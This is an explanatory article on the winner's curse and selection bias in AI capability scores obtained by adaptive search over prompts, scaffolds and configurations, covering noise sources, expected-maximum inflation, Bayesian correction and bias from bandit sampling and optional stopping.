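# Winner's Curse and Selection Bias in AI Capability Scores from Adaptive Search

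## What a score from adaptive search measures

To find out what an AI model can do, evaluators usually try different instructions, add tools, and build programs that let the model work in steps. They often report the score of the version that did best. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest one usually benefited from good luck, so it tends to exceed the true success rate of the version that earned it. This tendency is called the winner's curse. It is a form of selection bias because the error comes from picking the highest score, and it can occur even if every measurement was fair.

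An example shows how strong the effect can be. Call one complete way of running a model, with its prompt, tools, surrounding program, sampling settings and token budget, a configuration. An evaluator runs 20 configurations on 50 tasks each. All of them have a true success rate of 30%, meaning a 30% probability of solving a task from the intended set, so none is better than any other. The evaluator has decided in advance that an observed score of 40%, or 20 tasks out of 50, will count as crossing a danger threshold. One configuration gets there by luck about 8.5% of the time, which is the binomial probability of 20 or more successes in 50 attempts at 30% each. If the 20 scores are independent, the chance that all of them stay below 40% is 0.915 to the power of 20, or about 17%. At least one configuration therefore reaches the threshold about 83% of the time.

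Independence is a strong assumption because evaluators normally run every configuration on the same 50 tasks, and an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. The chance of a false alarm is then between 8.5% and 83%, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions for oil leases. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield, argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be one who has overvalued it. The petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer traces the term to their paper. In 1984 Harrison and March described a similar disappointment after decisions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

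### What evaluators vary, and why

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several instances of the model criticise each other. It also lists agent scaffolds, the programs around a model that let it act in steps, call tools and manage its memory.

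*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers only five scaffold components, such as planning instructions and working memory, each either on or off. That makes 32 configurations, and each additional component doubles the number. Testing them all soon becomes too expensive, so evaluators often search adaptively. They try a few configurations, then use the scores to choose which to try or repeat next.

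Evaluators have good reason to search, because default settings can badly understate a model's ability. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on the harder of two difficulty levels, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points above the worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the scores are not fully comparable.

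Starace's statistic also has a small winner's curse, because the best of three noisy scores minus the worst will usually be above zero even if the three scaffolds are equally good. Luck could explain much of the 4-point gap that Starace found for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the easier level, but it could hardly explain a 28-point gap.

A score from adaptive search measures the model and its scaffold together. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that if each model gets its own separately tuned strategy, the evaluator is comparing whole systems, so a higher score does not establish that the underlying model is more capable.

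Safety evaluators also search because a skilled attacker will try more than the default settings, and a test limited to those settings may miss what the attacker could get the model to do. This matters most near a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or other action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

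OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example of what follows from such a finding. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Critical is defined in words, which include, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. No single benchmark score can settle whether a model fits that definition, and OpenAI also relied on expert assessments. But scores inform the judgement, so a lucky score can lead to unnecessary delays and safeguards, and a search that is too weak can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it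 needs.

### Two sources of noise

A configuration with a true success rate of 30% can score 42% on 50 tasks for two reasons. The first is run noise, which arises because the same configuration may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The second is task noise, which arises because the 50 tasks are only a sample of those the evaluator cares about and may happen to suit the configuration. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls run noise "prediction noise" and task noise "data noise".

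Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put the two into one formula. Let ρ be the probability that the configuration solves a particular task, and τ² the variance of ρ from task to task. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

where E stands for the average over tasks. The τ² term is task noise and the other term is run noise. Suppose that half the tasks in the example are hard, with a 10% chance of success, and half are easier, with a 50% chance. The average is still 30%, τ² is 0.04, and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.17. With one run of each of 50 tasks, the score has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) of 6.5 percentage points. Ten runs of each task bring this down to 3.4 points. No number of runs can bring it below 2.8,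 because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. If the evaluator chose an unrepresentative mix, neither term captures the error.

Run noise is large enough to matter even on big benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next words. Each combination was run ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness. With one scaffold at that temperature, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% and reached 25.2% in its best run, so an evaluator who reported only that run would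 overstate the average by 2.9 points. On 50 tasks, run noise would be about three times as large, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

Repeating the runs averages out this noise, but doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the two-question lead will remain however many times the test is rerun. But a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, because the number correct has a standard deviation of about 5 from one set to the next.

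Only part of the task noise affects which configuration wins. If all 20 configurations face the same easy set, all their scores rise and none gets an edge. Task noise affects selection when particular tasks suit particular configurations, and there are signs that they do. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds around the same model, GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. Only 52 of the problems were solved by all five, and the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one other solved. Some of this disagreement is probably run noise, since two runs of a single scaffold would also solve somewhat different problems. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that run noise usually contributes more to the difference between them than task noise does. If the same holds between configurations of one model, repeat runs would remove much of the luck in a search. To expose the rest,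 the evaluator needs a held-out set of tasks that played no part in the search.

### Three quantities behind one score

Even without noise, it would be unclear which of at least three quantities a "best score" estimates. A change to the running example separates them. Suppose the model has 40 possible configurations, 39 with a success rate of 30% and one with a success rate of 60%. The evaluator picks 20 of the 40 at random, runs each on 50 tasks, and keeps the one with the highest score. Half the time, the search includes the good configuration, which then almost always wins. Otherwise, the winner is an ordinary configuration with a lucky score, typically about 42%. The table covers the case where the search misses the good configuration.

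| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's observed score | Share of the 50 search tasks that the winner solved | about 42% |
| Winner's success rate | Probability that the winner solves a fresh task | 30% |
| Procedure performance | Average success rate, on fresh tasks, of whatever configuration this search method returns with this budget | just under 45% |
| Attainable capability | Success rate of the best configuration that exists, found or not | 60% |

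A company about to deploy the winning configuration needs to know its success rate. Procedure performance is more useful for judging what other people would achieve with the model using the same method and budget. It depends heavily on the budget. In this case, it would be about 31% for a search that tried one configuration and nearly 60% for a search that tried all 40. Attainable capability is what a determined attacker with plenty of time might eventually reach. The right measure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the threat and on how much harm each kind of error would do.

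*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines procedure performance as an average over the tasks used in the search, the random choices inside the search method, and the fresh task on which the returned configuration is tested. Without a search, the paper notes, procedure performance is the same as the configuration's own success rate, because the configuration was fixed before anyone saw a result. The paper measures the winner's curse as the gap between the winning score and procedure performance, whereas Smith and Winkler compare the estimate with the true value of the chosen option. Averaged over many repeats of a search, the two gaps are equal, because procedure performance is the average of the winners' success rates. For any one search, they can differ widely. In the table, the observed score is 12 points above the winner's success rate but about 3 points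 below procedure performance.

The gap between 42% and 60% exists because the search missed the best configuration, not because of luck in scoring. Correcting for the winner's curse would lower the estimate to 30%, which is accurate for the winning configuration but even further from what the model can do. The same score can therefore overstate the winning configuration's performance and understate the model's capability.

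The winner's observed score can exceed what the model can actually do, which complicates the common defence that elicitation results are at worst too low. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability in its framework. Starace notes that the evaluation organisation METR treats its published figures in much the same way. This reasoning holds for the winner's true success rate, which can never exceed that of the best configuration in existence, but not for its observed score. In the original example, where every configuration has a success rate of 30% and no better one exists, a winning score of 42% is 12 points above the best success rate the model can achieve.

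### Retrying is different from selecting

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, also rises with more attempts. For a task with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks. If p is 30% on every task, pass@3 is about 66%. If p is 10% on half the tasks and 50% on the other half, pass@3 is about 57%. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, pass@3 stays at 30%.

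A score that counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can be much higher than a single-attempt score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, under one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of problems in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

The 52.9% figure applies to a user who can tell which attempt worked. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of pass@k, in which a verifier marks each answer as right or wrong. A programmer with a good set of tests has such a verifier, and so does an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked. Someone who asks a model for medical advice usually has no verifier, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant to them.

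When an evaluator picks the best of 20 configurations by their total scores on 50 tasks, any luck in the winning total will not help on the next task. Retrying with a verifier is different, because a user can do it on every new task and benefit each time. Picking the best of several complete runs has the same problem as picking the best configuration, and the best run's score estimates neither the single-attempt rate nor pass@3. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the models Opus and Qwen had the same best score over three runs, 0.80, but Qwen's results varied so much that its best was not reproducible.

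Retries can also be part of a configuration. If a scaffold generates five answers and picks one without access to the answer key, the whole procedure is a single configuration with its own success rate. The evaluator then has to make clear which number they are reporting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them without saying so. Pass@k scores are still subject to the winner's curse. If an evaluator estimates pass@5 for 20 configurations and reports the highest, that score will tend to be too high because it was selected from noisy estimates.

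## Theory of the best of many noisy scores

In the running example, 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 30%, and the best of them scores about 42% on 50 tasks. An evaluator can predict that 12-point excess before running anything. The simplest calculation assumes that the configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, so the excess depends only on how noisy each score is and how many configurations are compared. The inflation is smaller when the configurations really differ or are scored on the same tasks.

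### Equal configurations

A configuration's score is its true success rate plus an error. With a true success rate p and M tasks, the error has a standard deviation of e = √(p(1 − p)/M), which is 6.5 percentage points for a 30% success rate and 50 tasks. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, so that dividing each one by e gives a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all K configurations are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error. Its score is therefore inflated on average by e times κ(K), where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables.

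The largest of K independent values lies below x only if all of them do. The probability of that is Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single standard normal value lies below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

κ(K) = ∫ x · K · Φ(x)^(K−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. For most values of K the integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results up to K = 200, including 1.03 for four configurations and 1.87 for 20. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) provides a check. It gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of K values, which by symmetry is twice κ(K). For 50 values the distance is 4.498, and half of that matches the listed maximum of 2.249.

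In the running example, the inflation is 1.87 × 6.5, or about 12.1 points. The bell curve is a good approximation here, although scores on 50 tasks move in steps of 2 points. The exact binomial calculation gives an average winning score of 42.4%.

The table shows the inflation in percentage points for equal configurations with a 30% success rate and independent errors.

| Configurations (K) | κ(K) | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
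|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.6 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.3 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 17.8 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 5.6 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few configurations. On 50 tasks, going from one configuration to ten adds 10 points of inflation, and going from ten to 100 adds only 6 more. Adding tasks reduces the inflation, but slowly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that, for leaderboards, the winner's bias among tied entries shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. To bring the inflation in the running example below 1 point, an evaluator would need about 7,300 tasks.

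A common shortcut replaces κ(K) with √(2 ln K), which is accurate only when K is very large. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03. For 20 configurations it gives 2.45, which would raise the estimated inflation in the running example from 12.1 points to 15.9.

### When some configurations are better than others

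Configurations usually differ in their true success rates, so part of the winner's expected lead is real. Suppose these rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The scores then have variance s² + e², where s² comes from real differences and e² from errors. The winner's expected lead over the average configuration is therefore κ(K) · √(s² + e²).

To split that lead into a real part and a lucky part, consider the best guess of a configuration's true rate given its score. If both are normal, the best guess rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of the line is the covariance of true rate and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is s², because the error is unrelated to the true rate, so the slope is

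s² / (s² + e²)

This is the reliability ratio. If it is 0.4, a configuration that scores 10 points above average is, on average, really 4 points better. The same holds for the winner, because the evaluator chose it by looking only at the scores. The real part of its lead is the lead times the reliability ratio, and the rest is inflation:

inflation = κ(K) · e² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose that the true rates of the 20 configurations in the running example average 30% but have a spread of s = 5 points. The reliability ratio is 25/(25 + 42), or about 0.37. The winner scores about 45.3%, which is 15.3 points above the average. About 5.7 of those points are real and 9.6 are inflation, so its true rate is about 35.7%.

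The best of the 20 true rates would be about 39.3% on average. The search therefore returns a configuration about 3.6 points worse than the best one available, and reports a score about 6 points above the best one's true rate. These two errors add up to the inflation of 9.6 points. Testing on 200 tasks instead of 50 reduces both. The inflation falls to 3.3 points, and the winner's true rate rises to 37.8% because the evaluator picks a good configuration more often.

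Hu and Tang derive the same split for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. They identify it as the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring. They also show that a single candidate can produce a winner's curse if the evaluator keeps it only when it beats the current version. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the measured gain will usually fail this comparison, but when it passes, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by 1.53 standard deviations on average, or about 10 points if the standard deviation is 6.5. Counting the configurations tried doesn't capture this effect, because it comes from discarding unfavourable results.

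### Two configurations with a known gap

A search often ends with two serious contenders, and the case of two configurations has an exact formula that does not require a distribution of true rates. Let A's true rate exceed B's by d, let t be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, and let ε_A and ε_B be the errors in those scores.

If A wins, the inflation is ε_A, and if B wins it is ε_B. Either way, it equals ε_B plus an extra ε_A − ε_B that counts only when A wins. The average of ε_B is zero, so only the extra term matters. A wins when d + (ε_A − ε_B) is above zero. Averaging the normal variable ε_A − ε_B over just those cases gives

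inflation = t · φ(d/t)

With independent errors of 6.5 points each, t is √2 × 6.5, or about 9.2 points. If the two configurations are equally good, the inflation is 3.7 points, which agrees with the first row of the table. At a true gap of 10 points, the inflation is still 2.0 points because B wins about one time in seven. At a gap of 20 points, B almost never wins, and the inflation is only about 0.3 points.

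Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper simulates three options whose true values are evenly spaced, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1. The published results made the inflation seem to shrink much faster than it does as the spacing grows, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced them. The corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22 at a spacing of one standard deviation, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 at two. If configurations are 13 points apart and their errors have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the inflation is about 1.4 points, whereas the original figure implied 0.3.

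The two-configuration formula confirms the correction. For a gap of two standard deviations, it also gives 0.21, because the third configuration is too far behind to matter. The original figures closely match a different quantity, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best configuration, which leaves out the loss from picking the wrong one.

### Shared tasks

The calculations for 20 configurations have so far assumed independent errors, but evaluators normally run every configuration on the same tasks. Suppose that the errors of any two configurations have the same correlation r. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance r·e², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)·e². The shared part averages out to zero and gives no configuration an edge. Only the private parts compete, so

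inflation = e · κ(K) · √(1 − r)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) derives the general form of this step from independent to equally correlated variables. At a correlation of r = 0.5, the inflation in the running example falls from 12.1 to 8.6 points. The probability that at least one of the 20 configurations reaches the 40% danger threshold falls from 83% to roughly 47%, which is still more than five times the 8.5% for a single configuration.

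The correlation r between the errors of two scores is plausibly near 0.5. Wang found that on many benchmarks the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score. If both scores have standard error e, the variance of their difference is 2e²(1 − r), which equals e² when r is 0.5. Wang compared different models, and configurations of a single model may be more alike, so their r may be higher.

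Data from *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) suggest that errors are correlated across configurations. The study tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight configurations that varied the temperature, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. It scored all eight on four benchmarks, treated each configuration's accuracy on all the questions as its true rate, and simulated small tests by drawing questions at random. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.2 points when all configurations answered the same 64 questions. Independent errors of the same size would give about 8.5 points, so the results correspond to a correlation, r, of about 0.64. The other three benchmarks give values between 0.54 and 0.75.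 Errors might be less correlated across configurations with different tools or scaffolds.

Viakhirev and colleagues also used these data to compare two ways of allocating 64 questions. The winner's score exceeded its true rate by 3.5 points when all eight configurations answered all 64, and by 21.4 points when each answered eight questions of its own. Sharing the questions is clearly better if tasks are scarce, but it also used eight times as many model runs. Eight times as many answers per configuration shrink the errors by a factor of about 2.8, which leaves a factor of roughly two of the sixfold improvement for the sharing itself. If running the model is the main expense, the advantage of sharing is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

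The value of r depends on how the tasks differ in difficulty, because run noise is independent across configurations and only task noise can be shared. In the earlier example, half the tasks had a 10% chance of success and half had 50%. If all configurations have the same chance of solving any given task, r is 0.19 in that example. It is higher when most tasks are either almost always or almost never solved. Wang found that this pattern fits real benchmarks well, and under the same assumption it gives an r of exactly 0.5.

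In that case, ten runs of each of the 50 tasks cut the inflation from 8.6 to 2.7 points, exactly as much as one run of each of 500 tasks. However, repeating the runs does not reduce the task noise, including any that favours particular configurations.

When some pairs of configurations are much more alike than others, no single r describes every pair. Twenty prompts that differ by a few words may inflate the best score only slightly more than two or three distinct prompts would. Evaluators can estimate an effective number of configurations from the data.

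### When the bell curve fails

The normal approximation is worst when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. With 20 independent configurations, 50 tasks and a true rate of 5%, the formula predicts an inflation of 5.8 percentage points. The exact binomial figure is 6.4, so the winner scores 11.4% on average. With a true rate of 95%, the formula again predicts 5.8 points, but the exact figure is 4.6 because no score can exceed 100%. Dangerous-capability tests often start from low success rates, where the formula underestimates the inflation.

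Viakhirev and colleagues found that the normal model usually overstated how far the winning score exceeds the best true rate in their simulated small tests. The median ratio of the real excess to the predicted excess was 0.60 with a budget of 16 items and 0.96 with 1,024. The model was least accurate on tiny tests near the top of the scale. For three sets of small classifiers, all more than 95% accurate and tested on eight items each, it predicted an excess of nearly 8 points, while the real excess was just over 2.

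Their main result is a set of ceilings on the expected largest error that hold for any shape of error distribution. Let V be the sum of the variances of all K scores. If the errors are independent, the ceiling is √((K − 1)/(2K)) · √V. If no pair of errors is negatively correlated, it is ((K − 1)/K) · √V. In the running example, these ceilings are 20.0 and 27.5 points. Both also limit the inflation, because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error.

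The second ceiling is higher, even though positive correlation normally reduces the inflation, because it must hold for errors that are uncorrelated but depend on each other in contrived ways. The ceilings are useful as a safety check. If a score beats a threshold by more than the ceiling, ordinary selection luck can't explain the average excess, though the inflation in any one search can still exceed the average. As predictions, the ceilings overestimate the inflation, increasingly so as K grows.

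### Smith and Winkler's theorem

The winner's curse itself doesn't depend on normal errors or equal configurations. Smith and Winkler proved that if every estimate is unbiased, the expected value of the winning estimate minus the winner's true value is never negative. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in full, takes one line. Let w be the winner and b the option that is truly best, with estimates V_w and V_b and true values μ_w and μ_b. Then

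V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because w has the highest estimate. The evaluator didn't choose b for its estimate, so V_b − μ_b is zero on average, and the average of V_w − μ_w is therefore at least zero. It is exactly zero only if the same truly best option always has the highest estimate.

The theorem holds for any correlation between the errors, even if some estimates are noisier than others. But it requires each estimate to be unbiased, and an adaptive search can bias estimates by giving fewer runs to configurations that score poorly at first.

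Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The evaluator first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true rates before seeing any scores, and then uses the scores to update it. The mean of the updated distribution, called the posterior mean, replaces the raw score. With a normal prior centred on m, it is

posterior mean = m + (score − m) · s² / (s² + e²)

In the example with s = 5, this lowers the winner's 45.3% to 35.7%, its expected true rate. If the prior is right, the evaluator needs no further correction for having picked the winner, however many configurations competed. The posterior mean already takes all the scores into account, and the scores determine the winner, so knowing which configuration won adds no information.

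*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) states that the posterior needs no adjustment for selection if the true values and the data come jointly from the assumed distributions and selection acts on the two together. This holds on average over many searches in which the true rates vary as the prior describes. For one fixed set of true rates, the posterior mean can be too high or too low.

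Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by posterior means as well as reporting them. This rarely changes the winner if all configurations face the same number of tasks, but it can when the numbers differ. For example, under the same prior, with a mean of 30% and a spread of 5 points, a configuration that scores 45% on 20 tasks has a posterior mean of about 33%, while one that scores 42% on 200 tasks has a posterior mean of about 38%. The second is the better choice despite its lower score.

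### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects that the evaluator needs a source for these distributions. This is a serious problem for AI evaluations, because nobody knows in advance how much a new scaffold will help a new model. An error in the assumed spread can bias the result in either direction. If the evaluator assumes s = 5, the corrected score will still be about 4.5 points too high when the configurations are in fact all equal, and about 7 points too low when the true spread is 10 points.

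The Bayesian estimate also depends on the assumed average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* compares methods as the true average moves away from the assumed one. The Bayesian estimate gets steadily worse, while the uncorrected score gets better because luck affects selection less when true effects are large. The paper's hybrid method performs better than the plain Bayesian one when the assumed average is far from the true one.

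The most dangerous mistake may be to assume the wrong shape for the prior. In the earlier example, 39 of the model's 40 possible configurations have a success rate of 30% and one has a success rate of 60%. A normal prior with the correct mean and spread would turn a score of 60% on 50 tasks into an estimate of about 41%. A score that high almost certainly comes from the one good configuration, so a prior with the right shape would leave the estimate at about 60%. A routine correction could therefore hide the kind of breakthrough that a safety evaluator is looking for. Evaluators can estimate the prior from the scores themselves or from earlier searches, but 20 scores contain little information about one rare exception.

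### How the bias builds up during a test

The formulas describe a finished test, while *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows how the bias accumulates task by task. Suppose K equally good configurations work through the same tasks in the same order, and the evaluator keeps a running count of each one's successes. If the evaluator waits for one more task before picking the leader, another configuration may overtake it, so the expected gap between the winner's count and what its true success rate predicts grows a little. The paper calls this growth the selection premium and proves that the premiums for all the tasks add up to the total bias.

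The premium is largest when all configurations are tied, as they are at the start. It is zero when the leader is so far ahead that one task cannot change the order. For normal scores, the premium at task i is proportional to √i − √(i − 1), regardless of the number of configurations or the correlation between them. By the 26th task, it is less than a tenth of its initial size. More generally, in a long test, the first fraction α of the tasks produces a fraction √α of the total bias, so the first quarter of the tasks produces half the bias.

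In the running example, with independent errors, luck gives the leader about 3 extra successes after the first 12 or 13 tasks and about 6 after all 50. It would give about 12 after 200 tasks. The leader's score is therefore inflated by about 24 percentage points after the first 12 or 13 tasks, 12 points after 50, and 6 points after 200. An adaptive search that drops configurations after a dozen tasks acts on scores when they are most inflated.

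de la Pena and colleagues conclude that the bias builds up mainly in about the first √n of n tasks, and that its growth effectively stops once a leader has emerged. Their own formula does not support this for equal configurations. In a test of 100 tasks, the first ten produce about 32% of the total bias, and the other 90 produce the remaining 68%, because many small premiums add up. The conclusion fits better when one configuration is truly superior. Its lead eventually becomes too large for luck to overturn, and the premiums die away. The paper also proves that true differences between configurations can only reduce the excess of the winning score over the best true rate, so equal configurations are the worst case.

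The decomposition of the total also holds if the evaluator uses the results so far to decide when to stop, as long as the expected length of the test is finite and every configuration runs on every task used before the test stops. Most adaptive searches violate the second condition because they give promising configurations more tasks than the rest.

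## Theory of adaptive sampling and reused tasks

If an evaluator decides in advance to test each of 20 configurations on the same number of tasks, every score is an unbiased estimate, and the winner's curse arises only when the evaluator picks the highest. In an adaptive search, earlier scores also influence how many runs each configuration gets, when the search stops, and which configurations the evaluator writes next. Allocating runs based on earlier scores tends to make recorded scores too low, while stopping on a good result makes them too high. Writing new configurations in response to scores on the same tasks gradually fits them to those tasks.

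### How adaptive searches allocate runs

A bandit rule gives more runs to configurations that have done well so far. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with each configuration as one machine. Under the ε-greedy rule, the evaluator usually runs the configuration with the best average but, with probability ε, runs a random one. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add to each average a bonus that shrinks as runs accumulate, so little-tested configurations get another chance. Under Thompson sampling, the evaluator runs each configuration with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. Hu and Tang name two prompt optimizers, ProTeGi and TRIPLE, that treat choosing among candidate prompts as a bandit problem.

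In Bayesian optimization, the evaluator uses a fitted model to choose the next trial. The model predicts the success rate from settings such as the temperature or the number of worked examples, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The evaluator tries the configuration with, for example, the largest expected improvement over the best so far, then refits the model and repeats. Unlike a simple bandit rule, this method can use results from tested configurations to predict the success rates of similar untested ones. Like Smith and Winkler's posterior mean, the model's prediction for the winner needs no further correction for selection if the model is right, even though the evaluator ran some configurations more than others.

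### Why recorded averages tend to be too low

Suppose a configuration has a true success rate of 50%. The evaluator runs it once, then runs it a second time only if the first run succeeds. The recorded mean is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The expected recorded mean is therefore 37.5%, although every run had a 50% chance of success.

The bias comes from giving each recorded mean equal weight, regardless of how many runs it covers. Over many repeats, the configuration averages 0.75 successes in 1.5 runs, so its pooled success rate is exactly 50%. Records with unlucky early results stay short, so their means remain too low, while lucky ones get more runs, which tend to bring their means back towards the true rate.

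The effect is smaller in a more realistic search, but still large enough to matter. Suppose a configuration with a true success rate of 30% is tested on ten tasks and continues to a total of 50 only if it solves at least four. It is dropped 65% of the time, with an average score of 21.4%. When it continues, its final score averages 33.2%. Its expected recorded score is therefore 25.5%, which is 4.5 points too low.

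Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that this bias is general under two conditions. The first, "Exploit", means that if the search would run a configuration again at its current average, it would also do so at a higher average, all else being equal. The second, "Independence of irrelevant options", means that when the search passes over a configuration, that configuration's results do not affect which of the others it runs instead. Under these conditions, after any fixed total number of runs, the expected recorded mean of every configuration is at most its true rate. The two are equal only if the number of runs a configuration gets does not depend on its own results. Greedy rules, ε-greedy rules, common UCB rules and standard forms of Thompson sampling meet both conditions.

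In simulations with two or five options and 8 to 40 total runs, Nie and colleagues found biases of 0.25 to 0.37 standard deviations of a single run. For a configuration with a 30% success rate, that would be about 11 to 17 percentage points. The greedy rule still had a bias of about 0.2 standard deviations after 1,000 runs, because it may never return to an option that started badly. With ε-greedy, the bias almost vanished in long searches. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives the size of the bias for a class of stable bandit algorithms and shows that minimizing the reward lost on worse options may conflict with keeping the bias small.

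As one remedy, Nie and colleagues discuss taking two samples whenever the search picks an option, using one to guide the search and the other only to estimate the success rate. This estimate is unbiased but uses only half the runs. In an AI evaluation, the two samples must also use different tasks, because repeat runs on the same tasks share the task noise.

### When stopping and choosing push scores up

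Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that the negative bias is only part of the account. Let N be the number of runs a configuration gets, S its number of successes and p its true rate. Each new run succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, so the expected value of S is p times the expected value of N. Rearranging this gives

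expected value of S/N − p = −Cov(S/N, N) / E[N]

where Cov is the covariance. If high averages go with many runs, the bias is negative. In the 50% example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of runs is 1.5, which gives the bias of −12.5 points. If high averages go with few runs, the bias is positive.

Stopping on a good result has this second effect. An evaluator who runs the 50% configuration until its first success will record an average score of 69%, because a success on the first run ends the test at 100%. Suppose the evaluator instead tests the 30% configuration, checks the score after every ten tasks, and stops as soon as it is at least 40%, or after 50 tasks. The average recorded score is then 35%, and the chance of reaching the 40% danger threshold rises from 8.5% to about 44%. This happens even with a single configuration. Some statistical tests stay valid under this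 kind of repeated checking, but a plain comparison with a threshold does not.

Shin and colleagues call a rule optimistic if a better result from a configuration makes the search run it more often, stop sooner, or name it the winner. When only one of these decisions depends on the results, optimistic sampling pushes the configuration's mean down, while optimistic stopping and optimistic choosing each push it up.

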